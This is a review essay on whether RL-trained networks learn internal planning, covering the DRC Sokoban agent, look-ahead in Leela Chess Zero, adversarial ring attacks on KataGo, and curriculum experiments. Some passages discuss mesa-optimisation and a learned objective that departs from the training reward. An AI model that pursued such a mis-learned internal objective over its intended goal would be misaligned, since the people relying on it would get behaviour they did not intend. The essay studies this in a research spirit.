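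The later paper, which shares four authors with the earlier one, claims that the DRC is a mesa-optimiser. By then, Taufeeque and colleagues had directly observed competing routes in the network's activations. In one level, a box could reach its target by going down and then right, or right and then down. Both routes appeared at first, but one was slightly stronger and suppressed the other within a couple of moves. When the researchers removed the connections between the two sets of channels, both routes stayed active.

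So the network generates more than one candidate path and selects between them. It is harder to tell whether it evaluates them. Taufeeque and colleagues compare the activations to a Q function, which estimates how much reward an action will lead to. Targets contribute positive activation and obstacles negative activation, both of which spread along the path, and the network selects the path with the strongest activation.

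But the strength of a path doesn't measure how much reward it would earn. Because every step loses points, a longer route should have a lower value. The researchers tested this by starting the network with two unfinished routes, one 13 squares long and the other seven, each two squares from completion. The network chose the longer route, but it chose the shorter one when the longer route was three squares from completion instead of two.

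The network seems to favour the route that connects first or most strongly. In normal play this is usually the shortest route, because shorter routes take less time to build. Taufeeque and colleagues acknowledge that the learned values differ from the training reward in this way, but consider the difference benign.

Under the 2024 definition, which allows partial plans and rough evaluation, there is a reasonable case for calling this search, because the network tests whether routes are blocked and discards those that are. Calling the network a mesa-optimiser is harder to justify, because the clearest candidate for an internal objective doesn't penalise longer paths.

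The difference could affect generalisation. Suppose crossing some squares now carried a penalty. A planner that estimates each route's total penalty could switch to a longer route with a lower total once its estimates reflected the change, whereas one that picks whichever route connects first would have no basis for switching. Testing how the network responds to such a change would be more informative than further debate about the word "search".

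Bush and colleagues draw a more confident conclusion than the one in the 2024 paper. They say their agent uses something close to a bidirectional search that extends several plans in parallel, and their examples show it replacing routes that wouldn't work. However, most of this evidence comes from watching plans develop in levels they designed themselves. The pruning and suppression mechanisms could produce the same behaviour without estimating how good each complete plan would be.

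### Other networks and another game

A network can form a plan without the DRC's recurrent design. Taufeeque and colleagues also trained a ResNet, an ordinary convolutional network with 3.07 million weights and no memory of earlier moves. A probe of its activations predicted the directions of future box moves with an F1 score of 84.5%, close to the DRC's score. The ResNet must form its plan again from each new image, and the plan improves from layer to layer instead of from move to move. In their conference slides, Bush and colleagues report preliminary evidence of the same thing in their own ResNet.

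The ResNet solved 59.4% of medium-difficulty levels, compared with the DRC's 76.6%, although the ResNet had more than twice as many weights. This fits Hubinger and colleagues' suggestion that recurrence makes search easier to learn. But a DRC with one layer and one pass per move did worse than the ResNet despite being recurrent. Its probe scored 72.3% and was especially poor at predicting distant moves. The amount of computation per move therefore seems to matter as well.

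Most of what researchers know about learned planning in the DRC comes from one game, and Taufeeque and colleagues warn that another game or architecture might lead to a different algorithm. There is already some evidence of this from a DRC that Bush and colleagues trained on Mini PacMan, a small version of the arcade game. They describe its planning as "dynamic-horizon forward-facing", meaning that it seems to plan forwards over a varying number of steps instead of working from both ends.

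The same kind of network, trained by reward on Sokoban and Mini PacMan separately, thus appears to have learned two kinds of planning. This is what we would expect if training finds whatever method suits the environment, and it fits less well with the idea that demanding environments lead networks towards one general search procedure. However, the Mini PacMan results are preliminary, and because they come from a network trained on that game, they don't show how well a network trained on Sokoban would plan in it. Bush and colleagues consider it an open question whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

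## How far the Sokoban planner works beyond its training levels

The DRC's planning method suits boxes and targets, and researchers have tested how far it works within Sokoban by trying harder levels, levels with more boxes, and boards with up to sixteen times the area of those in training. The DRC handles extra boxes well but fails much more often on large boards, partly because its plans weaken with distance. A simple change to some of its weights fixes part of the problem.

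### Harder levels of the same size

Guez and colleagues made Boxoban's medium levels by generating new levels and keeping only those that a small trained DRC failed ten times. This DRC had one layer, made one pass per move, and had its memory wiped before every move. It solved about 95% of ordinary levels. For the hard set, they collected 3,332 medium-type levels that a DRC(3,3), trained on a mixture of ordinary and medium levels, had also failed ten times.

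A medium level is therefore one that a small network with no memory fails to solve. That network has to plan from scratch before every move, so the filter may select for levels where building up a plan over several passes helps.

Taufeeque and colleagues trained a DRC(3,3) and a ResNet only on ordinary levels, and recorded how many new levels of each kind the networks solved as training went on.

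| Training steps | DRC, ordinary | DRC, medium | ResNet, ordinary | ResNet, medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 95.4% | 47.9% | 87.8% | 18.6% |
| 500 million | 97.9% | 66.6% | 93.1% | 39.7% |
| 1 billion | 99.2% | 70.4% | 95.4% | 50.0% |
| 2 billion | 99.3% | 76.6% | 97.9% | 59.4% |

During the second billion training steps, the DRC hardly improved on ordinary levels because it already solved nearly all of them, but its solve rate on medium levels rose by six percentage points. Ordinary levels are therefore too easy to be a good test of its planning.

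The table also allows a fairer comparison of the two designs, at equal success on ordinary levels. The DRC after 100 million steps and the ResNet after a billion both solved 95.4% of ordinary levels, and their results on medium levels were also about equal. When both solved 97.9% of ordinary levels, the DRC was seven percentage points ahead on medium levels. Taufeeque and colleagues found that DRCs and ResNets with similar results on easier levels generally had similar results on harder ones. So recurrence makes Sokoban much quicker to learn, but there is little sign that it improves generalisation to harder levels.

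Training directly on medium levels works better. After a billion steps of it, Guez and colleagues' DRC(3,3) solved 91.5% of medium levels, compared with 70.4% for the DRC in the table at the same point. The gap is approximate because the two groups each wrote their own training code. Still, a network of this design can apparently learn to plan better than it does from ordinary levels.

A DRC with nine layers and one pass per move did better still, at 94%, and solved 80% of the hard levels in under 48 minutes. Guez and colleagues also ran Levin tree search, an explicit search algorithm, with a small DRC suggesting moves. It solved 94% of the hard levels but took 10 hours.

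### The number of training levels

Guez and colleagues also trained a large network, DRC(3,3), and a small one, DRC(1,1), on sets of 900,000, 10,000 and 1,000 ordinary levels. With 10,000 levels, the large network's success rate was 6.5 points lower on new levels than on its training levels, and the small network's was 33.5 points lower.

The large network did better on new levels even though it has about 300,000 more weights, and so more room to memorise levels. It also does about three times as much computation per move, which may make it easier to work out an answer than to remember one. The difference remained when the researchers trained both networks to imitate an expert player instead of training them by reward. On small training sets, the two made similar numbers of errors in training, but the large network was again better on new levels.

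Networks trained on only 1,000 levels did worse even on those levels. The researchers suspect that a bigger training set acts as a natural curriculum, because it includes enough easy levels for the agent to earn its first rewards and progress from there. Having many levels would therefore make the game learnable as well as discourage memorisation. These results support the importance of variety, but they don't test the effect of larger state spaces.

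### More boxes than in training

Guez and colleagues trained their networks on levels with four boxes, then tested them on boards of the same size with seven. The DRC(3,3) lost 3.5% of its performance and still solved over 90% of levels, while the DRC(1,1) lost 18.5%. The researchers cite a 34% loss for I2A, an earlier agent with a built-in learned model of the game.

On an open 8×8 board, the three extra boxes multiply the maximum number of states by more than 900. The performance of a planner that explored states one by one would probably have dropped much more than the DRC's did.

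To find the reason, Bush and colleagues built levels with extra boxes and targets and used their probes to watch the agent's internal plans develop. The agent still formed suitable plans, and the researchers suggest that it can generalise because it represents plans square by square. With path channels, each extra box starts another path. But more boxes also mean more paths that might cross and less free space, either of which could explain the small loss.

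Bush and colleagues also tried levels with no agent on the board, and the DRC still formed plans. A search that simulated the game move by move could not start, because there are no legal moves without an agent. The DRC can start at the boxes and targets and leave the agent's route until later. These examples are handmade, so they illustrate how the planner works but don't measure how often it succeeds.

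### Boards larger than 10×10

Most of the DRC is convolutional and can run on a board of any size. The exception is the final stage. It lists all the activations of the last layer in a fixed order, with 32 for each of the 100 squares, and connects each one to 256 hidden units:

$$10 \times 10 \times 32 \times 256 = 819{,}200 \text{ weights}$$

A 20×20 board would produce 12,800 activations instead of 3,200, and the network has no weights for the other 9,600.

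Taufeeque and colleagues replaced this stage with probes that predict the agent's next move from the activations at a single square. To turn the predictions from all the squares into one decision, they calculated a score for each action $a$:

$$\text{score}_a = 1.21\,\text{mean}_a - 0.06\,\text{max}_a + 0.21\,\text{share}_a + b_a$$

Here $\text{mean}_a$ and $\text{max}_a$ are the average and highest probe outputs for that action, $\text{share}_a$ is the proportion of squares with a positive output, and $b_a$ is a constant. None of these depends on board size. The method works because the network copies its choice of next move to every square before the final stage uses it.

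The replacement has only 135 parameters and is fairly rough. On medium levels, it predicted the next move correctly 77.9% of the time. A wrong prediction is not always a bad move, but a single bad push can lose a level, so the results below probably underestimate the plans inside the network.

The researchers tested the modified network on a large collection of existing Sokoban levels, allowing 1,000 moves on the big levels instead of the usual 120.

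| Board size | Levels | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides 10 or less | 486 | 221 (45%) |
| One side over 10 | 203 | 38 (19%) |
| Both sides over 10 | 484 | 64 (13%) |

In all, it solved 102 of the 687 boards that were larger than those in training, or 15%. The largest measured 18×21 and 14×27, which is 378 squares each and nearly four times the training area. (In their later paper, Taufeeque and colleagues describe this result as two to three times the training area, but the sizes listed in the earlier one support the higher figure.)

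The modified network also solved a 13×17 level from the XSokoban collection, but it solved only one of the collection's 40 levels without thinking steps and two with 128 steps. The largest XSokoban level listed as solved is 13×19. In most other collections, two to four thinking steps helped somewhat, but adding more did not.

The drop from 45% to 13% exaggerates the effect of size, because the larger levels often come from harder collections. Small levels can also be hard, and the network solved none of the 40 in Nabokosmos, which all fit within 10×10. Within two other collections, Sokoban Jr. 1 and Sokoban Jr. 2, larger levels were still harder, but the difference was much smaller. In Sokoban Jr. 1, the network solved 14 of the 19 levels with both sides over 10 and 37 of the other 41. In Sokoban Jr. 2, it solved 18 of the 40 larger levels and 8 of the other 14.

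### Why long routes fail

In Taufeeque and colleagues' long but simple zig-zag levels, the agent has to push boxes from the left side to targets on the right through a series of vertical lanes. The network solved these levels up to 15×15, which has five lanes, but failed from 16×16 upwards however many thinking steps it had. In the levels it failed, it pushed boxes through some of the lanes but never found the rest of the way.

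Their later paper includes a second example, the level described earlier in which a path growing from the target first takes a wrong branch and has to back up. The network solved it at 20×20 but failed at 30×30 and 40×40.

Taufeeque and colleagues examined the path channels and found what went wrong in the 40×40 level. The activations that mark a planned path weakened as the path grew, and the network couldn't extend it beyond 10 to 15 squares. In training, boxes and targets were never very far apart, so the weights only had to be strong enough for fairly short routes.

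A simplified calculation shows how quickly this can happen. If each new square of a path has $r$ times the activation of the previous one, then after $n$ squares the original strength $s_0$ has become

$$s_n = s_0\, r^n$$

With $r = 0.9$, the signal falls to 59% after five squares, 21% after 15 and 1.5% after 40. A network with such weights could do well on short routes and fail completely on long ones. The real network combines many filters, and its signal doesn't fade at a constant rate, but the same reasoning suggests why thinking steps didn't help. Extra passes can lengthen a path only while the signal at its tip is strong enough to switch on the next square.

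Dead-end filling doesn't have this problem, because a square that has become a wall is no weaker after a hundred rounds than after one.

The failures also depend much more on distance than on the number of states. The planner solved a 15×15 zig-zag level but failed on a 16×16 one. Going from four boxes to seven made little difference, even though it multiplies the number of states by far more.

### Repairing the plans by scaling the weights

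If the signals are too weak, strengthening the weights should help. Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the recurrent weights that update and maintain the network's memory by 1.2, without further training. Paths then stayed active longer, and the network solved much larger versions of both levels.

| Level | Original weights | Weights × 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Zig-zag | Solved up to 15×15 | Solved up to 25×25 |
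| Wrong branch | Solved at 20×20, not at 30×30 or 40×40 | Solved up to 40×40 |

This is strong evidence that fading caused these failures. The network's existing method could find the routes and needed only stronger signals to do so.

Taufeeque and colleagues give two different figures for the multiplier. In the main text, they attribute success on a 40×40 level to a multiplier of 1.4. In the appendix, they report that 1.2 solves the wrong-branch level at that size and show the network failing on it with 1.4. The appendix is more detailed, so 1.2 is probably correct for that level.

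Scaling the weights by 1.4 was too much. The plan got stuck in a loop and the network couldn't back up to try another path, while activations elsewhere on the board changed rapidly and chaotically. The likely reason is that stronger weights also stop the signals for failed paths from fading. In the simplified calculation, multiplying 0.9 by 1.2 gives 1.08, so signals grow until they reach the maximum the network allows. A factor of 1.4 gives 1.26, and small errors would grow quickly too.

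With a scaling factor of 1.2, paths still faded in much larger levels. The researchers also tried scaling all the weights, or only those of the path channels, but neither worked as well. They report successes on two kinds of handmade level, so it would be useful to know whether the stronger weights also help on the collection of existing levels, and whether they hurt performance on ordinary 10×10 boards.

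### What training on larger boards could fix

The network's failures on large boards have at least three causes, and training on larger boards would affect each differently. The discussion below is partly prediction, because the DRCs in both of Taufeeque and colleagues' papers trained only on 10×10 boards.

Training a DRC on 20×20 boards wouldn't remove the limit set by its output layer, which would then accept only 20×20 boards. Designers can avoid this limit by combining the predictions from all squares, as the probes do. If they trained the combining step together with the rest of the network, it would probably also choose moves more accurately.

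Of the planner's problems, the fading of signals over distance is the one that training on larger boards would be most likely to fix. Because a single multiplier helped so much, better weights must exist quite close to the network's current ones, and training would move the network towards them if boxes and targets were often further apart. Training could also adjust the weights for pruning at the same time, which a single multiplier can't do. It is less clear whether the signals would then hold over any distance or only up to the size of the new training boards.

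Longer routes also take more time to plan. In the 20×20 wrong-branch level, paths grew seven to ten squares from the box and the target within the first four moves. Thinking steps or pacing can give the planner more time on a larger board, as long as the signals don't fade.

The third cause is the planning method. The modified network failed 265 of the 486 levels that were no larger than its training boards. Fading probably doesn't explain most of these failures, though the rough replacement for the output layer must have caused some. Running the original output layer on the same levels, with extra walls added around the smaller ones, would show how many. The other failures presumably involve boxes that get in each other's way or combinations of pushes that the network's local rules can't compute.

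Training on larger boards might help the network handle more of these conflicts, especially if those boards also had more boxes. But Mao and colleagues' analysis suggests that no network of fixed size can solve Sokoban in general, so we should expect such training to raise this limit without removing it.

### Changed rules and other games

None of these tests changes the rules or goal of Sokoban, so they don't show how the network would perform if either changed.

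Guez and colleagues also got good results with DRCs on Mini PacMan, five Atari games and Boxworld, in which the agent uses coloured keys to open matching boxes. They trained a new network for each game, so these results don't show whether anything learned in one game would help in another.

Bush and colleagues' levels with moving walls are the closest that the main studies of the DRC come to changing the rules. In some levels, a wall appears during play and blocks the obvious route for a box, while in others a wall disappears and opens up a better one. In the examples, the agent still formed suitable new plans.

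This shows that the agent can change the plan it makes at the start of a level. However, it is a mild test of generalisation, because every layer receives information about the current board on each pass. Once a wall has moved, the board is an ordinary Sokoban level, and the network can prune and extend paths as usual. A harder test would require the agent to plan for the change in advance, for example by waiting beside a wall that opens every ten moves instead of pushing a box the long way round.

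## Chess and Go: what very large state spaces have produced

Chess has more than $10^{40}$ possible positions and Go has about $10^{172}$, so no network could hold an activation for more than a tiny fraction of them. If large state spaces select for general search, strong chess and Go networks should be good places to find it.

The best-known programs complicate this test because their designers supplied a search. AlphaZero, which learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself, combines a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search. The network outputs a policy, which gives a probability for each move, and a value, which estimates who will win. The program chooses a move roughly as follows:

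1. The search follows a line of play from the current position, favouring moves with a high policy probability or good results so far, until it reaches a position it hasn't examined.
2. The network estimates the value of that position, and the search uses this to update its estimates for the moves that led there.
3. After many repetitions, called visits, the program plays the move it has explored most.

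People wrote this search, so only planning that the network does without it counts as learned. The search still influences what the network learns, because training adjusts the policy to match how often the search explored each move. A network that looked ahead internally could predict these frequencies more accurately.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a strong chess engine modelled on AlphaZero. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines its network without the tree search. The network is a transformer with 109 million weights and 15 layers, and it keeps a separate list of activations for each square. It reaches a rating of over 2600 on the chess site Lichess when choosing each move in one pass.

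The researchers wanted positions that simple heuristics would probably get wrong. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles and kept the roughly 22,500 that Leela solved but a smaller network could not. In one of them, White sacrifices a knight on g6, a pawn takes it, and White's rook moves to h4 for checkmate. The rook move is the third move because the researchers count each player's turn separately.

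They found three kinds of evidence that the network uses the third move when choosing the first:

- Patching: they ran the network on a slightly altered position, then copied its activations at one square into a run on the original position. In layer 10, doing this at the square where the third move lands lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to cut a probability of 50% to 13%. Apart from the altered square and the first move's landing square, the most influential other square in each puzzle had an average effect of 0.55.
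- Cutting a connection: transformers move information between squares through components called attention heads. One head often carries information from the third move's landing square to the first's. Setting that single connection to zero, out of about 1.5 million, lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles.
- Probing: a simple probe predicted the third move's landing square with 92% accuracy. The same kind of probe managed 15% on an untrained copy of the network.

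The researchers designed the patching test to exclude simple heuristics. They chose alterations that changed Leela's preferred move but hardly affected the smaller network, so the activations they copied were likely to matter for whatever Leela can do that the smaller network can't.

These results clearly meet the prediction condition for a causally represented plan, but only part of the causality condition. Disrupting information about the third move makes Leela less likely to play the correct first move, but the researchers didn't replace the third move with another and check whether Leela's first move changed to suit it. Leela also computes each move afresh from the current position, so an edited plan couldn't carry over to later moves as it does in the DRC.

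### How far ahead the network looks

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the analysis to the fifth and seventh moves, which are the player's third and fourth turns. Probes predicted the seventh move more accurately from Leela than from an untrained network, but their accuracy was still low. Patching the fifth move's landing square affected Leela's choice in most types of puzzle, though the size of the effect varied a lot.

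Much of this variation depended on which moves landed on the same square. For example, the effect was strong when the opponent captured on the square the player had just moved to and the player then moved elsewhere. It was weak when the player's next move landed where the opponent had just moved. These patterns had similar effects later in the sequence, so the network seems to reuse some of the same mechanisms at different depths. The head Jenner and colleagues found also carried information back from the fifth move.

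Cruz then tested whether the network considers alternatives, using 609 puzzles in which Leela gave each of two good lines of play a probability of about one half. Disrupting the first move of one line made Leela more likely to choose the other. Disrupting the third move of one line often had the same effect, even though Leela was choosing only the first move.

This is the best evidence that Leela compares possible futures, which Taufeeque and colleagues' definition of search requires. It doesn't show Leela estimating the outcome of each line and choosing the line with the higher value. Making one move more likely also makes the others less likely, because the probabilities must add up to 100%. Cruz accepts that the behaviour could be sophisticated pattern matching.

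Leela's internal mechanisms also appear specific to chess. One attention head matters most in positions that lead to checkmate, and another is more active in positions that don't. Jenner and colleagues identified 78 heads whose connections resemble the moves of knights, bishops or rooks. Blocking the relevant heads at the square where the third move landed substantially weakened Leela's preference for the correct first move in 60% of the puzzles they tested. If a new version of chess gave the knight a longer jump, the knight heads would presumably still follow the old one. Cruz suggests testing Leela on slightly changed rules, which would be much more informative about general search than finding a deeper line in ordinary chess.

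### How much of its strength look-ahead explains

None of these studies measured how much of Leela's playing strength comes from look-ahead. Jenner and colleagues chose difficult tactical puzzles and do not claim that Leela looks ahead in every position. Most of the puzzles they removed were easy enough for the smaller network to solve, so Leela may need little look-ahead for those.

In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read out, at each layer, the move that Leela would choose if it stopped there. They made these shortened versions play each other and calculated their Elo ratings, the standard measure of chess strength.

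| Where the network stops | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Before the first layer | 351 |
| Layer 5 | 993 |
| Layer 10 | 1082 |
| Layer 11 | 1117 |
| Layer 12 | 1356 |
| Layer 13 | 1670 |
| Full network | 2268 |

The rating roughly doubles over the last three layers. Information from the third move reaches the first move's square at around the same layers, so look-ahead may contribute to the increase. But these layers do other things too, and their effects can't be separated from the table alone.

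Sandmann and colleagues also found that look-ahead doesn't always determine Leela's move. In 8,648 puzzles, an intermediate layer chose the winning move but the full network chose another. Leela solved 23,601 puzzles that met the same selection criteria. When the researchers repeated their earlier tests on the failures, they found that the network still represented the winning line and that this representation affected its output. A probe predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles.

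The winning line involved a sacrifice in 87% of these failures, and Leela usually replaced the correct move with a quiet one. Later layers generally gave more weight to safe play, so the researchers edited the activations to reduce the weight the network gave to the opponent's threats. This corrected 71.7% of the failures. On a separate set of 10,000 puzzles, a similar edit raised the success rate from 88.6% to about 92.4%, although Leela then failed some puzzles that it had solved before.

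When the researchers ran the search used in training on the puzzles the network had failed, it devoted 93.1% of its visits to the correct move on average. The network seems to have learned a preference for safety that works in most games but sometimes outweighs what it finds by looking ahead.

Leela therefore combines look-ahead with strong heuristics. To measure their relative importance, researchers would have to disable look-ahead without damaging anything else and then have the network play complete games. Disabling only look-ahead would be difficult because the attention heads involved probably have other uses.

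### Circular groups in Go

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid. Adjacent stones of the same colour form a group, and a player captures a group by filling all its liberties, the empty points next to it. A group can become permanently safe by enclosing separate empty spaces, called eyes, that the opponent can't fill.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program to exploit KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any human. Their program lets KataGo form a large ring of connected stones, then surrounds and captures it. It won all 1,000 games against KataGo's network without search, 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo searched with 4,096 visits per move, and 72% of 50 games at ten million visits. Human amateurs could still beat the program.

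KataGo typically predicted a win with over 99% confidence until shortly before it lost its circular group, often until the last move before the capture. It therefore badly misjudged circular groups, even though the positions were legal and on the normal board. In a comment on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, KataGo's developer David Wu reports that the error often disappears when someone edits the position to break the circle, even if the other tactical features stay the same.

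Wu has suggested that the network assesses a group by passing information between neighbouring stones, such as the number of liberties found so far on one side of the group. This works in a chain or a branching group, but in a ring the count can go round and include the same liberties more than once. He suspects the actual error concerns eyes more than liberties. Nobody has confirmed this mechanism, but it resembles what happened in mazes, where dead-end filling worked on branching paths and failed on loops.

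KataGo evidently learned to assess most groups very well, but its method did not work for every shape. This also counts against an argument in Du's *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* (2023), which examines another Go network. The post suggests that Go's large board and single type of piece encourage networks to learn general algorithms, such as counting a group's liberties regardless of its size or shape.

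### Retraining on the positions it misjudged

KataGo's developers began including circular positions in its training in December 2022. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested the resulting networks and two further defences. The first was nine rounds of alternately training an attacker and retraining KataGo. The second was a new Go program trained with a vision transformer instead of KataGo's convolutional network. A vision transformer can pass information directly between distant parts of the board.

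| Defence | Win rate of a newly trained circular attack |
|---|---|
| Circular positions in KataGo's training, as of May 2024 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 78% |

All these results are at 65,536 visits per move. Retraining protected KataGo well against attacks it had already encountered, but new attackers beat it using rings of other sizes or with different arrangements of stones inside, differences that look small to a human player. Defending got somewhat easier, so a lot more retraining might eventually work, but these networks had not learned a rule that covered circular groups in general.

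The vision transformer also misjudged circular groups, which suggests that convolutional networks are not the cause. It did so even on 11×11 boards, so the error doesn't require the full 19×19 board. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely remaining cause. A program playing copies of itself encounters only the positions that those copies create, and if both sides evaluate a circular group as safe, neither may have a reason to attack it.

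These experiments provide much more evidence about evaluation than about planning. KataGo's search has the rules built in and can examine circular groups like any others, but it relies on the network to evaluate positions where the line of play hasn't reached the capture. More visits helped, but even ten million were often not enough. The researchers did not look for future moves in the network's activations, so we don't know whether it plans internally.

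Even if a large state space led a network to learn a general search procedure, the network could still fail in unusual positions by misjudging where its plans would lead.

### Learning on small boards and playing on large ones

A standard AlphaZero network accepts only one board size. *Train on Small, Play the Large* (Ben-Assayag and El-Yaniv, 2021) replaced it with a graph neural network that treats each square as an object connected to its neighbours. Ben-Assayag and El-Yaniv kept the tree search and trained the program by self-play on small boards of Othello, Gomoku (five in a row) and Go. They then played it against AlphaZero programs that had trained for about three to ten times as long on the board size used in the match.

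| Game | Training boards | Match board | Score against AlphaZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Othello | 5×5 to 8×8 | 16×16 | 54% |
| Othello | 5×5 to 8×8 | 20×20 | 84% |
| Gomoku | 5×5 to 9×9 | 17×17 and 19×19 | 100% |
| Go | up to 9×9 | 15×15 | 77.5% |

Each square can be empty or hold either player's piece, so an Othello board with $n$ squares has at most $3^n$ arrangements, or about $10^{30}$ at 8×8 and $10^{191}$ at 20×20. (The paper lists only 262,144 states for 8×8, apparently from computing $64^3$ instead of $3^{64}$.) The program extrapolated successfully to boards with vastly more states.

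However, the AlphaZero opponents were probably weak. Ben-Assayag and El-Yaniv had limited computing power, so they used a smaller network than the original AlphaZero did, and they suggest that the version they trained for 19×19 Gomoku needed a stronger network or more training. The rise from 54% to 84% in Othello may therefore reflect AlphaZero's difficulty learning on the larger board rather than better play by the new program.

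Results against a fixed opponent are easier to interpret. The new program scored over 75% at every board size against a simple program with hand-written tactical rules. On a 16×16 Othello board, it scored 85% after three days of training on small boards, while the same design scored 32% after three days of training on 16×16 boards. Games on small boards are shorter and take less compute, so the difference probably reflects faster learning and doesn't show that smaller state spaces produce more general methods.

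The program ran 100 tree-search simulations per move throughout. The search works the same way on any board, so we can conclude that the network's move suggestions and evaluations carried over well enough to guide it. We can't tell whether the network itself learned to plan. A version that judged the board only from smaller sections scored 5% against AlphaZero at 16×16, so local patterns alone were not enough.

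KataGo also trains on a mixture of board sizes. Its original training run included 4.2 million games, according to Wu's *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019), and later networks trained for much longer. Even with the mixed board sizes and longer training, the networks still had the problem with circular groups. As in mazes, working on boards of different sizes didn't guarantee that the network could handle a different structure.

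### Comparing these networks with the ones trained on grids

Leela was trained differently from the DRC, so the number of chess positions may not explain why it learned to look ahead. The DRC learned from rewards alone, whereas Leela's policy learned to reproduce the results of an explicit search that had already identified which moves led to good positions. Leela's look-ahead is still learned, since nobody specified how the network should make its predictions, but its training guided it towards planning far more directly than Sokoban rewards guided the DRC.

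Leela also has about 85 times as many weights as the DRC, and the extra capacity could support more look-ahead, more heuristics or both. Even the small Othello boards have too many states for a network to store, so comparing them with large boards doesn't show how state spaces that fit in the activations differ from those that don't.

Leela combines look-ahead with learned preferences. This fits the view that large state spaces favour heuristics, and also a weak version of Garriga-Alonso's argument, that large state spaces encourage some planning. These games give little support to the stronger claim that large state spaces make planning more general. Leela's look-ahead has been studied only in ordinary chess, and the Go programs failed on an unfamiliar structure even though the rules were unchanged.

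## Experiments that change the size and variety of training environments

Chess and Go programs train in enormous state spaces, but nobody has trained matching programs in small ones for comparison. To find out whether a large state space makes planning more general, researchers would have to train the same network in small and large state spaces, with the same rules and number of levels, and compare the results on new kinds of puzzle. No published experiment appears to have done this. Bush and colleagues found planning in their Sokoban agent but left the role of the environment's dynamics to future work.

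Researchers have varied the number of levels, how they choose them, the range of tasks and the size of the grid. Almost all of these experiments measured how well agents performed without checking whether they planned.

### The number of levels

Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) introduced the 16 Procgen games, including the original cheese maze, in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*. For each game, they made training sets of 100 to 100,000 levels, trained agents on each set for 200 million steps, and tested them on the full range of levels. Agents with small training sets did far better on levels they had seen than on new ones. Agents needed as many as 10,000 training levels to close the gap.

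In many of the games, training scores also rose once the training set was large enough. The researchers think a larger set acts as a natural curriculum, which Guez and colleagues also suspected in Sokoban. Larger networks did better on new levels too, even though they had more capacity to memorise the training levels.

In another experiment, the levels always came in the same order, and the agent had to finish each one to reach the next. Agents became competent at the first several levels, but tests with the levels in shuffled order showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

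These results concern how well agents performed rather than whether they planned. Procgen is also poorly suited to studying planning, because its designers wanted success to depend mainly on recognising important objects and responding with the right movements.

Agents seem to need more training levels to generalise in mazes than in most Procgen games. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, trained agents on mazes from 3×3 to 25×25 in which they saw only the 9×9 patch around them. A sizeable gap between training and test performance remained even with 20,000 training mazes. The agents had to remember where they had been, which may be why mazes were harder. Each training set mixed small and large mazes, so the experiment doesn't show whether maze size made a difference.

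An agent with a built-in planner may need fewer training levels to generalise. In *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao (2025) trained agents to cross 12×12 grids to a goal while avoiding lava. One agent, Skipper, proposes intermediate locations, estimates how hard it is to get from one to another, and plans a route through them. Zhao trained Skipper and a model-free agent on 1, 5, 25, 50 or 100 levels, or on a new level every episode.

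When trained on 50 levels, the model-free agent did well on those levels but poorly on new ones, where Skipper did much better. The model-free agent caught up only when every training episode had a new level. By then it might have learned some planning, or just better heuristics, but Zhao's comparison of success rates can't distinguish the two. Director, another agent with a built-in planner, did well when trained on a single level but got rapidly worse as the number of levels grew.

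### Choosing the levels

Randomly generated mazes are often too easy or impossible, so a large number of them may contain few useful lessons. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, trained a network to build the mazes instead. Their method, PAIRED, also trains a second agent on the same mazes as the main one. The builder's reward is the main agent's regret:

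$$\text{regret} = U(\text{second agent}) - U(\text{main agent})$$

where $U$ is the reward an agent earns. An impossible maze gives the builder nothing, because both agents fail. A maze that both solve equally well gives it nothing either. The builder does best with the easiest maze that the second agent can solve and the main agent can't, since quick solutions earn more reward. As the main agent improves, the mazes have to become harder.

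The researchers then tested the agents on two difficult layouts designed by a person, called Labyrinth and Maze.

| Training levels | Labyrinth solved | Maze solved |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0% | 0% |
| Built to minimise the agent's reward | 10% | 0% |
| Built by PAIRED | 40% | 18% |

*Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) replaced the builder with random editing. Its method, ACCEL, starts from empty rooms, adds or removes a few blocks, and keeps the edited levels where it estimates the agent's regret is high. Small edits can change the solution completely. In one family of three levels, the agent starts with nearly the same view each time but has to explore in different directions to find the goal.

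Agents trained by ACCEL on 15×15 levels solved 53% of 51×51 mazes. The next best method, which replays randomly generated levels with high regret, reached 25%, and the others failed. On 101×101 mazes, ACCEL's success rate was 7–8%.

A 51×51 maze has more than eleven times the area of the training levels, so this is substantial extrapolation. However, Parker-Holder and colleagues report that the successful agents roughly followed the left-hand rule, which means following the wall on the left until the goal appears. It doesn't require comparing routes and needs almost no memory, so it works about as well in a large maze as in a small one, given enough time.

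The agents had over 5,000 steps, which was plenty of time to search the maze by following a wall. A 51×51 maze without loops has roughly 1,300 open squares, and a wall follower moves between any two neighbouring squares at most once in each direction, so it needs at most about 2,600 forward steps, plus turns. The agents also saw only a small area in front of them, so they couldn't have worked out the whole route at the start. Planning would have been more useful with a shorter time limit and a view of the whole maze.

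Like dead-end filling, wall following depends on the maze's structure. If the goal is next to a section of wall disconnected from the rest, an agent following the outer wall may circle forever without reaching the goal. ACCEL's training levels were varied enough to produce a rule that extrapolates to larger mazes, but this rule would be unreliable in many mazes with loops. By contrast, adding loops to Knutson and colleagues' training mazes made extrapolation worse.

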